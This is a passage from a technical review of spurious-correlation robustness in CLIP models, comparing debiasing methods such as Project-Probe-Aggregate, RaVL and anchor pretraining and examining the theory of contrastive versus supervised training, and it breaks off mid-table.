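Zhu and colleagues state that this rule minimises the average error over equally weighted groups. However, the rule adds the groups' scores, while the optimal rule would add their corrected probabilities, which can give a different answer. The two rules give the same answer when the bird and the background contribute separately to the score, as in the example.

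An ablation with ResNet-50 shows which parts matter. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Projection, no correction for group size | 54.4 | 29.4 |
| Correction for group size, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| Both | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| Correction with the true group labels | 86.8 | 91.5 |

The correction for group size accounts for most of the improvement on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the projection adds another 21 points. Replacing the inferred groups with true group labels would add only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, so the inferred groups are good enough. Replacing the linear probe with a more flexible adapter lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 78.2% and left it almost unchanged on CelebA, at 91.5%.

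### Comparing the methods that keep the encoder frozen

The published comparisons between these methods depend heavily on whose version of the contrastive adapter is used. Each cell again gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Method and source | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapter, Zhang and Ré | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |
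| Contrastive adapter, rerun by You and colleagues | 69.9 / 70.5 | 64.0 / 90.2 | 86.1 / 95.5 | 76.1 / 93.1 |
| Feature recalibration, You and colleagues | 76.9 / 77.6 | 73.7 / 81.1 | 88.2 / 96.8 | 84.8 / 87.8 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate, Zhu and colleagues | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |

Feature recalibration beats the rerun adapter in every comparison, but with ResNet-50 it scores well below the adapter results that Zhang and Ré originally reported. The rerun adapter scored 64.0% on CelebA, compared with their 90.0%, which suggests that the adapter is sensitive to its settings.

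Zhu and colleagues call feature recalibration the previous best method and report improving on it by 7.4 points on Waterbirds and 17.4 on CelebA with ResNet-50. Their results table also lists Zhang and Ré's original figures, which they improve on by 0.6 and 1.1 points. The lead on CelebA with ViT-L/14 is larger, at about six points, but that would be only ten people if the worst group is the 180 blond men.

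HSFM (Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026), the newest method in this family, edits a small set of training embeddings so that a linear classifier trained on them does better on the validation images with the highest loss. On CLIP ViT-H embeddings, it raised worst-group accuracy from 68.4% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 50.0% to 81.0% on the researchers' harder version of CelebA. Average accuracy also rose. HSFM finds the hard images without group labels, but the researchers used validation group labels to select the model. Half of the birds in each class of the Waterbirds validation set appear on a mismatched background, which gives HSFM many more examples of the rare combinations than the training set contains.

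### Naming the cue in the training loss

Yang and colleagues let the engineer describe the spurious feature in words. To find candidate features, they run an object detector over the training images and compare CLIP's accuracy on images with and without each detected object. A person then judges whether the object is part of the class. For example, CLIP's ResNet-50 recognised only 30.8% of ImageNet's baby pacifiers in images without a baby. Because a baby is not part of a pacifier, it counts as a spurious feature.

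They then train the projection layers and leave both encoders frozen. The loss combines several terms:

- CLIP's own loss, applied to images paired with prompts for their class.
- An image term that draws images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.
- A language term that does the same with prompts.
- A spurious term that separates the groups from each other, for instance waterbirds on water from waterbirds on land.

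The spurious term can work on images, which requires a background label for each one, or on prompts, which requires only the names of the backgrounds. Either form partly opposes the class terms, which pull the two waterbird groups together. The spurious term is meant to keep "water" and "waterbird" as distinct concepts in the model.

The abstract reports worst-group gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 32 for ViT-L/14 over ordinary training with a classification loss. Most of that improvement comes from using CLIP's own loss, as the Waterbirds results show:

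| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 / 90.8 | 34.0 / 88.5 |
| Classification loss | 54.4 / 93.5 | 58.1 / 96.8 |
| CLIP's own loss | 77.1 / 81.3 | 89.7 / 97.2 |
| With the spurious term on prompts | 77.5 / 84.7 | 89.7 / 97.1 |
| With the spurious term on images | 77.5 / 83.2 | 90.5 / 96.9 |

Naming the background adds at most 0.8 points to worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues rely more on heat maps of the image regions that support each class. They score how well each map overlaps the bird's bounding box, relative to the map for the wrong class. In the ResNet-50's worst group, the score was 0.128 after training with CLIP's own loss and between 0.499 and 0.587 with the extra loss terms. The ViT-L/14's score hardly changed. Like the maps for CounterAnimal, these maps are only indirect evidence.

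Ordinary training also matched the new loss on pacifiers, with both reaching 96.2% accuracy on the worst group. That test had only 50 images per class and two classes, pacifiers and water bottles. Yang and colleagues left out CelebA because CLIP's accuracy did not fall for blond men, which supports the suspicion that CLIP's worst zero-shot group on CelebA is often a different one.

### Correcting regions instead of whole images

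A company that fine-tunes CLIP on product photographs and their descriptions may have no class labels and may not know which cue is spurious. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case by working with image regions. It needs a separate set of images with class labels but no group labels.

It first divides those images into regions, embeds each region and clusters similar ones, so that one cluster might contain flowers and another butterflies. It keeps a cluster if its regions are often the ones that best match the wrong answer when the model makes a mistake. It then ranks the remaining clusters by how much their presence changes accuracy. For cluster $c$ and class $y$ the measure is

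$$
G_c^y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})
$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the accuracies on images with and without such a region, and $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of those images. If the model recognises 90% of 80 butterflies with flowers and 50% of 20 without, the gap of 0.40 gets a weight of 0.4, which gives 0.16. The method adds up the absolute values over the classes.

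The second stage fine-tunes the model again with CLIP's usual loss, plus terms that match the class name to the best region outside the suspect cluster and push the suspect regions away from the class names. The model can then no longer rely on a flower in the image to match it to a butterfly caption.

Varma and colleagues tested the discovery stage on 654 fine-tuned models with known spurious correlations. On average, 61.8% of the ten top-ranked regions showed the right cue. The closest baseline, a random ordering, scored 21.2%, and the 191% improvement reported in the abstract is relative to that. The regions came from the datasets' bounding boxes, which a user would seldom have.

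The correction had a smaller effect. In the 106 settings built from real photographs where discovery had worked best, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% with standard fine-tuning, 37.7% with fine-tuning that repeated images from the underrepresented groups, and 40.8% with the correction. The abstract's "8.2%" is the relative difference between the last two figures; the absolute difference is 3.1 points.

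RaVL's first stage may be more useful than its second because it can reveal cues that nobody suspected. In a PubMedCLIP model for medical images, it found that metal clips in patients' clothing raised accuracy on X-rays of enlarged hearts by 15.3 points. It also found that CLIP ViT-B/16 was 48.2 points better at recognising fast food restaurants when a shop sign was visible. Whether a sign is a spurious feature of a fast food restaurant is debatable, so a person still has to judge the results.

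### Training the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas go further and retrain the image encoder before it sees the task. Their background-invariant anchor pretraining needs cut-out objects and a varied collection of background photographs:

1. Paste one bird onto $K$ random backgrounds and embed each picture $x_k$ with the original encoder $f^*$.
2. Average the embeddings and scale the result to length one. This vector is the bird's anchor, $a$. (It has nothing to do with the anchors of the contrastive adapter.)
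3. Paste the same bird onto many new backgrounds, and train a copy of the encoder, $f$, to place every picture $x$ at the anchor.

The two formulas are

$$
a=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^*(x_k)}{\left\|\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^*(x_k)\right\|},\qquad
\mathcal{L}=1-\cos\big(f(x),a\big)
$$

CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, so averaging the embeddings of the same bird on different backgrounds preserves the object part while reducing the influence of any one background. In the main experiments, each bird's anchor was an average over ten backgrounds.

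This is the retraining that raised a probe's worst-group accuracy from 24.5% to 91.8% on a Waterbirds training set with no mismatched birds.

However, the pretraining images include the rare combinations. Their birds and backgrounds come from the same collections as those in Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas exclude all the birds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, and since Waterbirds uses every picture in the CUB collection, the birds that remain are the 4,795 in its training set. The encoder therefore trains on images of the same ducks in forests and on streets before the probe trains on images of them only on water.

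To separate the effect of these images from that of the method, Zaazou and Thomas trained a control encoder on the same pasted pictures with ordinary class labels. It scored 71.4%. About 47 of the 67 points gained could therefore come from seeing the birds on varied backgrounds, and the anchors account for the other 20. This split depends on the checkpoint. In separate runs that started from different CLIP models, the results were:

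| Original training data | Ordinary probe | Control | Anchor pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 19.6 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| DataComp | 20.1 | 63.6 | 91.8 |
| MetaCLIP | 22.3 | 83.9 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI | 20.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 |

For OpenAI's model the anchors add less than four points, which is within the variation between runs. Their clearest advantage is consistency.

Two further experiments suggest that on Waterbirds, the averaging matters less than training the encoder to map many images to one point. With $K=1$, where the anchor includes one arbitrary background, worst-group accuracy was still 87.1%. Zaazou and Thomas also replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. That encoder scored 90.2% on Waterbirds, but only 11.7% and 7.1% on the worst groups of two CounterAnimal tasks, which use natural photographs.

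The full method transfers to real images. On the two CounterAnimal tasks, telling bramblings from bulbuls and ptarmigans from prairie chickens, it improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over the original encoders and did clearly better than the control. Each task had only two species, and results for some of the trained methods varied by five points or more between runs.

NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied settings, provides stronger evidence. Zaazou and Thomas pretrained the encoder on cut-out vehicles, excluding trucks and motorbikes, then trained probes on pairs of vehicles whose backgrounds predicted the class, such as cars on grass and trucks on water. For cars against trucks, worst-group accuracy rose by 30 points over CLIP's original embeddings. The encoder had seen no cut-out trucks, so it had learned something about vehicles in general, not only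 about its training classes.

With only 50 cut-out birds, the method came within 3% of its result with the full set, provided that each bird appeared on at least 16 backgrounds. Using rough bounding boxes instead of exact outlines lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%.

However, the method only works for cues that can be separated from the object in the picture. Zaazou and Thomas say that it would not work on CelebA, where the cue is part of the person. It also makes CLIP much worse at recognizing scenes. Across the 24 scene types they tested, mean zero-shot accuracy fell from 89% to 27%, and accuracy on classrooms fell from 93% to zero. Training the encoder further on Waterbirds sharply reduced the gain, so they advise keeping the encoder frozen after pretraining.

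### Choosing a method and checking the result

These results suggest trying the cheapest option that fits the data:

1. Rule out a misplaced threshold and misleading class names before training anything.
2. If a few hundred images have group labels, train a group-balanced probe and use it as the standard that other methods must beat.
3. If rare combinations exist but nobody has labelled them, try Project-Probe-Aggregate. With ResNet-50 and two classes it trains only 4,096 weights.
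4. If there are no rare combinations and the cue is the background, consider anchor pretraining. Run the control on the same pasted images as well, because it may be nearly as good.
5. If the cue is part of the object, as in CelebA, collect images of the missing combinations. None of these methods has been shown to work without them.

The corrected model then needs several checks, the first of which is for spurious features that the method did not target, such as the object beside the car in UrbanCars. RaVL's search for suspicious image regions is one way to look for them. Yang and colleagues leave open whether their loss can handle several spurious features at once.

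Average accuracy should weight each group by how often it will occur in practice. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, feature recalibration raises worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, but its average accuracy of 77.6% is 16 points below that of ordinary training in the same study. If birds on mismatched backgrounds are as rare in use as they are in the training set, the corrected model will make more mistakes overall.

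Changing the encoder can hurt its zero-shot performance on other tasks, so it is worth retesting the tasks the old encoder handled, including some that depend on the background. Keeping the original encoder for those tasks avoids the loss but requires storing and running two models. An adapter or a probe avoids the problem if other tasks keep using the original embeddings.

If the real task has no group labels, researchers should also repeat the whole procedure without using them for tuning. They can fix the settings in advance or choose them by worst-class accuracy. Project-Probe-Aggregate is well suited to this because its theoretically recommended setting, $\tau=1$, is close to the best values on Waterbirds (1.2), CelebA (1.0) and a third benchmark (0.9). Zhu and colleagues came close to such a test on BAR, a set of photographs of actions in typical and untypical places, which has no validation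 set. Using the last checkpoint and $\tau=1$, their method scored 76.8% on the worst group with ResNet-50. An ordinary probe scored 54.9%, but zero-shot classification reached 74.4% without any training.

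## What theory says the contrastive objective learns

Fine-tuning can reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. That reliance may come from CLIP's contrastive loss, which trains it to match images with their captions. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that under certain conditions this training resists spurious correlations better than training on class labels. A year later, Wang and colleagues used almost the same mathematical model to explain their CounterAnimal results, and proved that CLIP can do worse than random guessing. The two results are compatible and differ mainly in how strong the background is relative to the object.

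### One core feature and one spurious feature

In the model, two numbers describe each scene. The core feature $z_c$ might be how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and the spurious feature $z_s$ how watery the background is. The class is $y=\pm1$, the background type is $a=\pm1$, and

$$
z_c\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_c^2),\qquad z_s\sim\mathcal N(\mu a,\sigma_s^2),\qquad \Pr(a=y)=p
$$

The core feature has an average size of 1, so $\mu$ measures the strength of the background relative to the bird. $p$ is close to 1 in training and one half in testing. A fixed linear map turns the core and background features into a long image vector, another turns them into a text vector, and both vectors include random noise. The caption therefore describes the whole scene, including how this bird differs from a typical one.

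Each encoder is a single matrix, $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text. With $s_{ij}$ as the dot product between the embeddings of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss over $n$ pairs is

$$
\mathcal L=\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\|W_I^\top W_T\|_F^2
$$

The first part rewards higher similarity for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. The second part, with strength $\rho$, stops the weights from growing without limit. Unlike CLIP's actual loss, this loss has no softmax, and the embeddings can have any length.

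These simplifications give an exact solution. Apart from a constant factor and a small error, the trained model multiplies each image feature by each text feature and weights the product by their covariance in the training data. A prompt that names only the class has a core feature of $\pm1$ and a spurious feature of 0, so the model predicts "waterbird" when

$$
(1+\sigma_c^2)\,z_c+\mu(2p-1)\,z_s>0
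$$

The background gets a weight even though the prompt doesn't mention it, because watery images tended to come with captions about waterbirds.

### When CLIP does worse than guessing

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues assumes a correlation close to 1, a core feature that varies more than the spurious one, a large training set, and image and text vectors with at least on the order of $n$ entries. The key condition is a strong background:

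$$
\mu\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_c^2+2}{2}
$$

With high probability, the zero-shot error on images whose background conflicts with the class is then at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, and the accuracy on images whose background agrees is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_2)$, apart from terms that vanish as $n$ grows. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and

$$
\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_c^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_s^2}},\qquad
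\kappa_2=\frac{-2\mu p-\sigma_c^2}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_s^2}}
$$

When $\sigma_c^2=1$, $\sigma_s=0.5$, $\mu=2$ and $p$ is close to 1, the condition holds because it requires $\mu\ge1.5$. The denominator is $\sqrt{4+9\times0.25}=2.5$, so $\kappa_1=-1/2.5=-0.4$ and $\kappa_2=-5/2.5=-2$. The model gets at least 66% of the conflicting images wrong and at least 98% of the agreeing images right.

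The proof contains two errors, but its conclusion still holds. It uses $2\mu p-1$ for the covariance between bird and background, where the definitions give $\mu(2p-1)$, and it sets the background of a conflicting test image to $-1$ instead of $-\mu$. With the correct values, the bird and the background both get a weight of 2 in the example. A waterbird on land then has an average score of $2\times1-2\times2=-2$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5$, so the error is 81%. Accuracy on agreeing images is 99.6%. For correlations close to 1, the published bounds are always conservative.

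### Two ways that captions can help

Xue and colleagues identify two advantages of training on captions. The first comes from contrast within a class. Suppose a gull with $z_c=1.5$ and a duck with $z_c=0.5$ are both on water with $z_s=1$. A supervised classifier is trained to label both images "waterbird", and the water predicts that label as well as the birds do. A contrastive model must also match each image to its own caption. The water is the same in both images, so only the difference between the birds can help. That difference produces the extra $\sigma_c^2$ in the weight on the bird.

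With $\mu=1$, $\sigma_c=1$, a correlation close to 1 and a background that barely varies, the weights are 2 for the bird and 1 for the background. Zero-shot accuracy is about 69% on conflicting images and 93% on agreeing ones, or 81% overall. No classifier could exceed 85% overall, because the bird features of different classes overlap. For supervised training, Xue and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that accuracy is at most one third on conflicting images and two thirds overall.

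The second advantage comes from features that appear in several classes. If every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a supervised classifier can't distinguish the tree from its green colour. But a photograph of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background, and if the caption mentions it, a contrastive model can learn that trees don't have to be green.

Consider 100 classes arranged in 50 pairs of opposites. Each pair has a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size 2, which always agree in training. The features of the other 49 pairs also appear in every image, at half strength and with random signs. After multiplying all the weights by 50, matching core features have a weight of $1+49\times0.25=13.25$, and the link from "green" in an image to "tree" in a prompt has a weight of 2. For a bare tree, the "tree" prompt scores

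$$
13.25\times1+2\times(-2)=9.25
$$

No other prompt can score above 8.625, so the prediction is correct. If the features never appeared outside their own classes, the weight of 13.25 would fall to 1. The "tree" prompt would then score $-3$ and its opposite would score 3, so the model would be wrong.

The theorem behind this example can require many classes. Suppose the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, and other classes show both at a third of their strength. The supervised classifier's accuracy is then at most about 55%, while the contrastive model reaches 100%. The proof needs more than 3,584 classes in this case, which is a lot for a labelled dataset but not for data from the web.

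### The assumption that separates the two results

The comparison below uses the first mechanism, because that is the model the two papers share.

| Premise | Xue and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders and loss | Linear | The same |
| Captions | Describe object and background exactly | The same |
| Test prompt | Names only the class | The same |
| Average strength of the background, $\mu$ | 1, equal to the object | At least $(\sigma_c^2+2)/2$ |
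| Supervised training | At most one third correct on conflicting images | No theorem |

The two papers disagree because the strength of the background differs between them, while the captions are equally informative in both. Setting $\mu=1$ in Wang and colleagues' formula for $\kappa_1$ gives Xue and colleagues' accuracy formula. For $\sigma_c=1$ and a correlation close to 1, the contrastive model falls below chance on conflicting images once $\mu$ exceeds about 1.41.

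Wang and colleagues interpret a large $\mu$ as a background that takes up much of the image. This fits the results on COVAR, where CLIP's accuracy fell when the object filled less of the image. But nobody has measured $\mu$ for a real encoder, and its value would vary with the object and background.

Theorem 1 also doesn't cover supervised training, so it can't establish that CLIP's objective has no advantage over supervised training. For a rough comparison, we can calculate what logistic regression on the same two features would learn from unlimited data. The table shows percentage accuracy on conflicting images, with $\sigma_c=1$ and $\sigma_s=0.5$.

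| Background strength | Correlation | Contrastive model | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 100% | 69 | 9 |
| 2 | close to 100% | 19 | below 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 23 | about 33 |

In the second row, the worked example for Theorem 1, the contrastive model does worse than chance but still beats the supervised classifier. In the third row, the supervised classifier does better. With one exception in every 20 images, a supervised classifier with enough data learns how much to rely on the background, while the contrastive model's weights hardly change.

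The supervised theorem that Xue and colleagues rely on applies only when at most one training image in 2,001 conflicts with the correlation, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds. It also requires at least 100 conflicting images, so the training set needs more than 200,000 images.

Xue and colleagues also argue that the advantage requires zero-shot classification, because training a linear probe reintroduces supervised learning. Results on Waterbirds only partly support this. Training a probe greatly reduced worst-group accuracy for CLIP's ResNet-50 but greatly improved it for ViT-L/14.

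### What the captions need to say

In the linear model, the background keeps its weight of $\mu(2p-1)$ whether or not the captions mention water. The prediction for a class prompt depends only on how each image feature varies with what the captions say about the *object*, and images with water in them still tend to have "waterbird" in their captions.

Describing the object in detail does help. If every caption says only "waterbird", without distinguishing gulls from ducks, the weight on the bird falls from $1+\sigma_c^2$ to 1. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma_c=1$, accuracy on conflicting images drops from 69% to 50%.

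The second mechanism works only if captions mention features unrelated to the image's class, such as the bare tree behind the wolf. For the model to classify everything correctly, captions must mention about 90% of these features in the example with 100 classes, but only 9% with 1,000 classes. Below the threshold, accuracy is at most 50%. Captions that contain only the class label don't improve robustness.

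A non-linear analysis reaches a different conclusion about omitted backgrounds. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that captions may omit some features and randomly misdescribe others. They prove that the best possible encoders then represent only the features that captions report reliably. If captions omitted lakes, for example, the embedding would not represent them, even if they often appeared with ducks.

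The two analyses differ because they make different assumptions about the encoder and the loss. In Cai and colleagues' model, the image determines every feature exactly, and a flexible encoder can identify the bird without using the lake. Once it has, the lake adds no information about the caption. The linear loss rewards each correlation separately, even when one feature makes another redundant.

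Cai and colleagues' result holds for the global optimum of a substitute loss with unlimited data, and they note that CLIP's loss may have a different optimum. Real encoders seem to discard less information than that optimum would. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) points out that contrastive losses preserve what image and text share but are not designed to remove what only one of them contains. Web captions often mention the pond, and when they do, even Cai and colleagues' theory predicts that the embedding will represent it.

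*SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that raising the share of long, detailed captions in the training data tends to lower CLIP's general performance. This result isn't about spurious correlations, but it suggests that the contrastive loss doesn't make full use of the extra detail.

### ColoredCOCO

To test their theory, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine object classes on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of each class's images have a background colour assigned to that class, and the remaining 20% are spread over ten other colours. In the shifted test, each class appears on the eight colours assigned to the other classes.

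They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models with the contrastive loss, using either captions that name only the object or captions that also name the background colour. For comparison, they added a new classifier to the image encoder and trained the whole network on class labels. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Model and training | Usual colours | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, not fine-tuned | 69.67 | 68.33 |
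| ResNet-50, object captions | 95.67 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50, object and colour captions | 94.11 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 94.44 | 5.33 |
| ViT-B/16, not fine-tuned | 73.11 | 71.22 |
| ViT-B/16, object captions | 97.89 | 21.00 |
| ViT-B/16, object and colour captions | 97.11 | 1.67 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 94.78 | 1.33 |

Random guessing would score about 11%, so most of the fine-tuned models follow the colour even when it points to the wrong class. Wang and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss brings no meaningful gain over supervised fine-tuning. This holds for the ResNet-50, where supervised fine-tuning did slightly better. The exception is the ViT-B/16 with object captions, which scored 21% with the contrastive loss and 1.33% with supervised fine-tuning. The results don't include repeated runs, so this gap could be a real advantage or chance variation in one training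 run.

Neither set of captions tests the advantages that Xue and colleagues describe. "A photo of a" followed by the class name is a class label in sentence form. Adding the colour distinguishes images within a class, but only by the spurious feature. No caption describes how one dog differs from another or mentions a second object. Both theories therefore predict heavy reliance on colour here.

To test whether CLIP's text encoder had failed to capture the captions' meaning, Wang and colleagues also ran a second experiment with coloured digits, replacing the captions with perfect codes for the digit and the colour. Contrastive and supervised training again gave similar results. In a two-class version where digit and colour each matched the label 90% of the time, both had 50.1% accuracy when the colours were reversed. This similarity is not surprising, because with these codes the contrastive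 model amounts to a supervised classifier with a second output for the colour.

Xue and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the classes were the digits 0–4 and 5–9, but the simulated captions could name the exact digit. Contrastive training was more robust than supervised training when the captions named the digit, but much of the robustness disappeared when they named only the class. Naming the exact shade of the background made little difference. The linear theory predicts these effects.

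### What fine-tuning can show about pre-training

The untuned models lose only 1.3 and 1.9 points on the shifted colours, so fine-tuning created almost all of the reliance on colour. ColoredCOCO therefore can't show that pre-training causes a similar problem, but it does show that the contrastive loss gives little protection against a strong shortcut in the fine-tuning data.

Pre-training is a very different task from training on ColoredCOCO. A batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs from the web contains thousands of different captions, which colour alone can't match to their images. ColoredCOCO has nine object captions, so each batch contains many exact duplicates. The loss treats an identical caption from another image as a mismatch, whatever features of the object the model learns.

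In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker (2024) added artificial shortcuts to image-text data and found that contrastive models mainly learned features representing the shortcut, whether they were trained from scratch or fine-tuned. But an artificial shortcut can be far more reliable than a correlation in web data, such as the one between ducks and ponds.

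### From linear encoders to CLIP

The linear theory assumes that the bird and the background are already separate numbers in the input. A deep encoder has to learn to detect both from pixels, and it may learn the easier one first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies this for a supervised network on a task that no linear classifier can solve, and proves that standard training favours the shortcut. *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Han and Chen, 2024) analyses a simple non-linear network trained contrastively. It finds that the signal-to-noise ratio determines how well the network generalises, and that adding text can improve the features. It compares training with text only to contrastive training on images alone, so it doesn't settle whether captions are better than labels.

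Theorem 1 also depends on its simplified loss, which penalises large weights, whereas a second-order approximation of CLIP's softmax loss penalises large similarities between mismatched pairs. Under the similarity penalty, the best linear solution is whitened, as with linear probes. If the captions describe only the bird, the background's weight is then exactly zero, which agrees with Cai and colleagues. If they also describe the background, its weight becomes negative. In the theorem's worked example, accuracy would be about 97% on conflicting images and 52% on agreeing ones, the reverse of the theorem's result.

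Real CLIP models don't show that reversed pattern on Waterbirds or CounterAnimal, so this version doesn't reliably predict their behavior either. A result that reverses depending on the penalty is weak evidence about a deep network trained on web data. The theorems are more useful for choosing which conditions to vary in an experiment than for predicting how much CLIP relies on a background.

Xue and colleagues varied two of those conditions in non-linear models, using captioned photographs from MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions and testing on six altered versions of ImageNet. Most of these models were small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. Replacing the captions with class labels made the models less robust. Removing the comparisons between images of the same class had no clear effect on the small networks, but it reduced robustness when the encoders were trained from scratch.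 For a given accuracy on ordinary images, the contrastive models did better than supervised models on the altered ones. However, their accuracy on ordinary images was lower, so the two kinds of model had similar scores on the altered images.

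## Comparing language supervision with other ways of training

The theorems' predictions for CLIP depend on how strongly a real encoder represents the background, which nobody has measured. An experiment can avoid this problem by training one model with captions and another without them, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their mistakes. Few studies have come close to this, and most of those measured accuracy on new collections of photographs, which is weak evidence of how a model performs on groups such as waterbirds on land.

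### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Besides the captions, five things can affect how a model handles an unusual background: the training images, architecture, amount of computation, label space (the set of categories the model learns to tell apart) and classifier on top of the encoder. A simple comparison of OpenAI's CLIP with an ImageNet classifier holds at most one of these constant.

| | CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
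|---|---|---|
| Images | 400 million from the web | 1.28 million from ImageNet |
| Architecture | ResNet-50, slightly modified | ResNet-50 |
| Computation | 12.8 billion image views | Usually a few hundred million at most |
| Label space in training | Any text | The 1,000 test classes |
| Classifier on top | Text prompts | A final layer trained on ImageNet labels |

If CLIP recognizes a duck in a forest more reliably than an ImageNet model does, the cause may be the captions or the larger number of ducks in forests among CLIP's 400 million web images. CLIP may also do worse because the ImageNet model was trained on the exact categories in the test, as it was in the CounterAnimal comparison.

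### Adding captions to ImageNet

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared training on captions with training on class labels, using the same images for both. To get the captions, they recovered the text that originally accompanied ImageNet's photographs. Many of the photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that still had their titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images with both a class label and a caption. For example, one photograph of a drake has the title "Reflected Duck" and tags that include "lake", "water" and "bird".

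They trained one ResNet-50 on these images with captions and CLIP's contrastive loss, and another with class labels and an ordinary classification loss. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the label-trained model. Contrastive training reached 50.5% when each caption was just a template containing the class name, so the contrastive loss did not cause the first model's lower accuracy.

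Since the accuracies differ so much, Fang and colleagues compared the models by effective robustness:

$$
\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)
$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve, fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, that predicts a model's accuracy on a shifted test from its ImageNet accuracy. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the original test set with new photographs. OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6, so their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is roughly 6 points.

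On most of the shifted tests, the models trained with captions followed the same trend as those trained with labels, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The second experiment kept the images from YFCC-15M, which were known to produce robust CLIP models, and removed most of the language. The dataset contains 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 trained on the images alone with SimCLR, which matches two altered copies of the same picture, and fine-tuned it to classify the 1.7 million photographs whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Each kept about 53% of its ImageNet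 accuracy. The CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions kept only 32% to 37%, depending on which shifted tests are included, though it also had a different architecture.

Neither the prompts nor the contrastive loss explained CLIP's robustness. Across more than a hundred prompt variations, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing random guesses into the model's predictions had the same effect. Contrastive models trained on ImageNet images alone showed little or no effective robustness.

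Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are varied. Captions help indirectly, by allowing researchers to collect such varied images without labelling them by hand. The evidence is good, although the comparison model that was meant to do without language still took its labels from captions.

Results on the shifted tests are weaker evidence about spurious correlations. The tests include sketches, artwork and new photographs, but only ObjectNet deliberately puts objects on random backgrounds, and it also rotates the objects and changes the viewpoint. A model that needed water to recognise a duck would lose no accuracy on new photographs of ducks if they were also on water.

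### When captions help

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP with SimCLR because the two use nearly the same loss and differ mainly in what they match each image with. They used the same ResNet-50 architecture, training images and random image alterations for both. Some differences remained. For example, CLIP needs a separate text encoder, and SimCLR compares each image with twice as many mismatches.

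When the images were altered only by the cropping that CLIP normally uses, CLIP's average accuracy fell by 10% and SimCLR's by 50%. Ignoring this effect could easily have changed the result, because the two methods were only 1.5 points apart on COCO, the first dataset in the table. The figures are average accuracies of linear probes on 12 recognition tasks, in per cent. BLIP is a model that writes captions for images.

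| Training images | SimCLR | CLIP, original caption | CLIP, one BLIP caption | CLIP, five captions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0 | 57.5 | – | 61.3 (human) |
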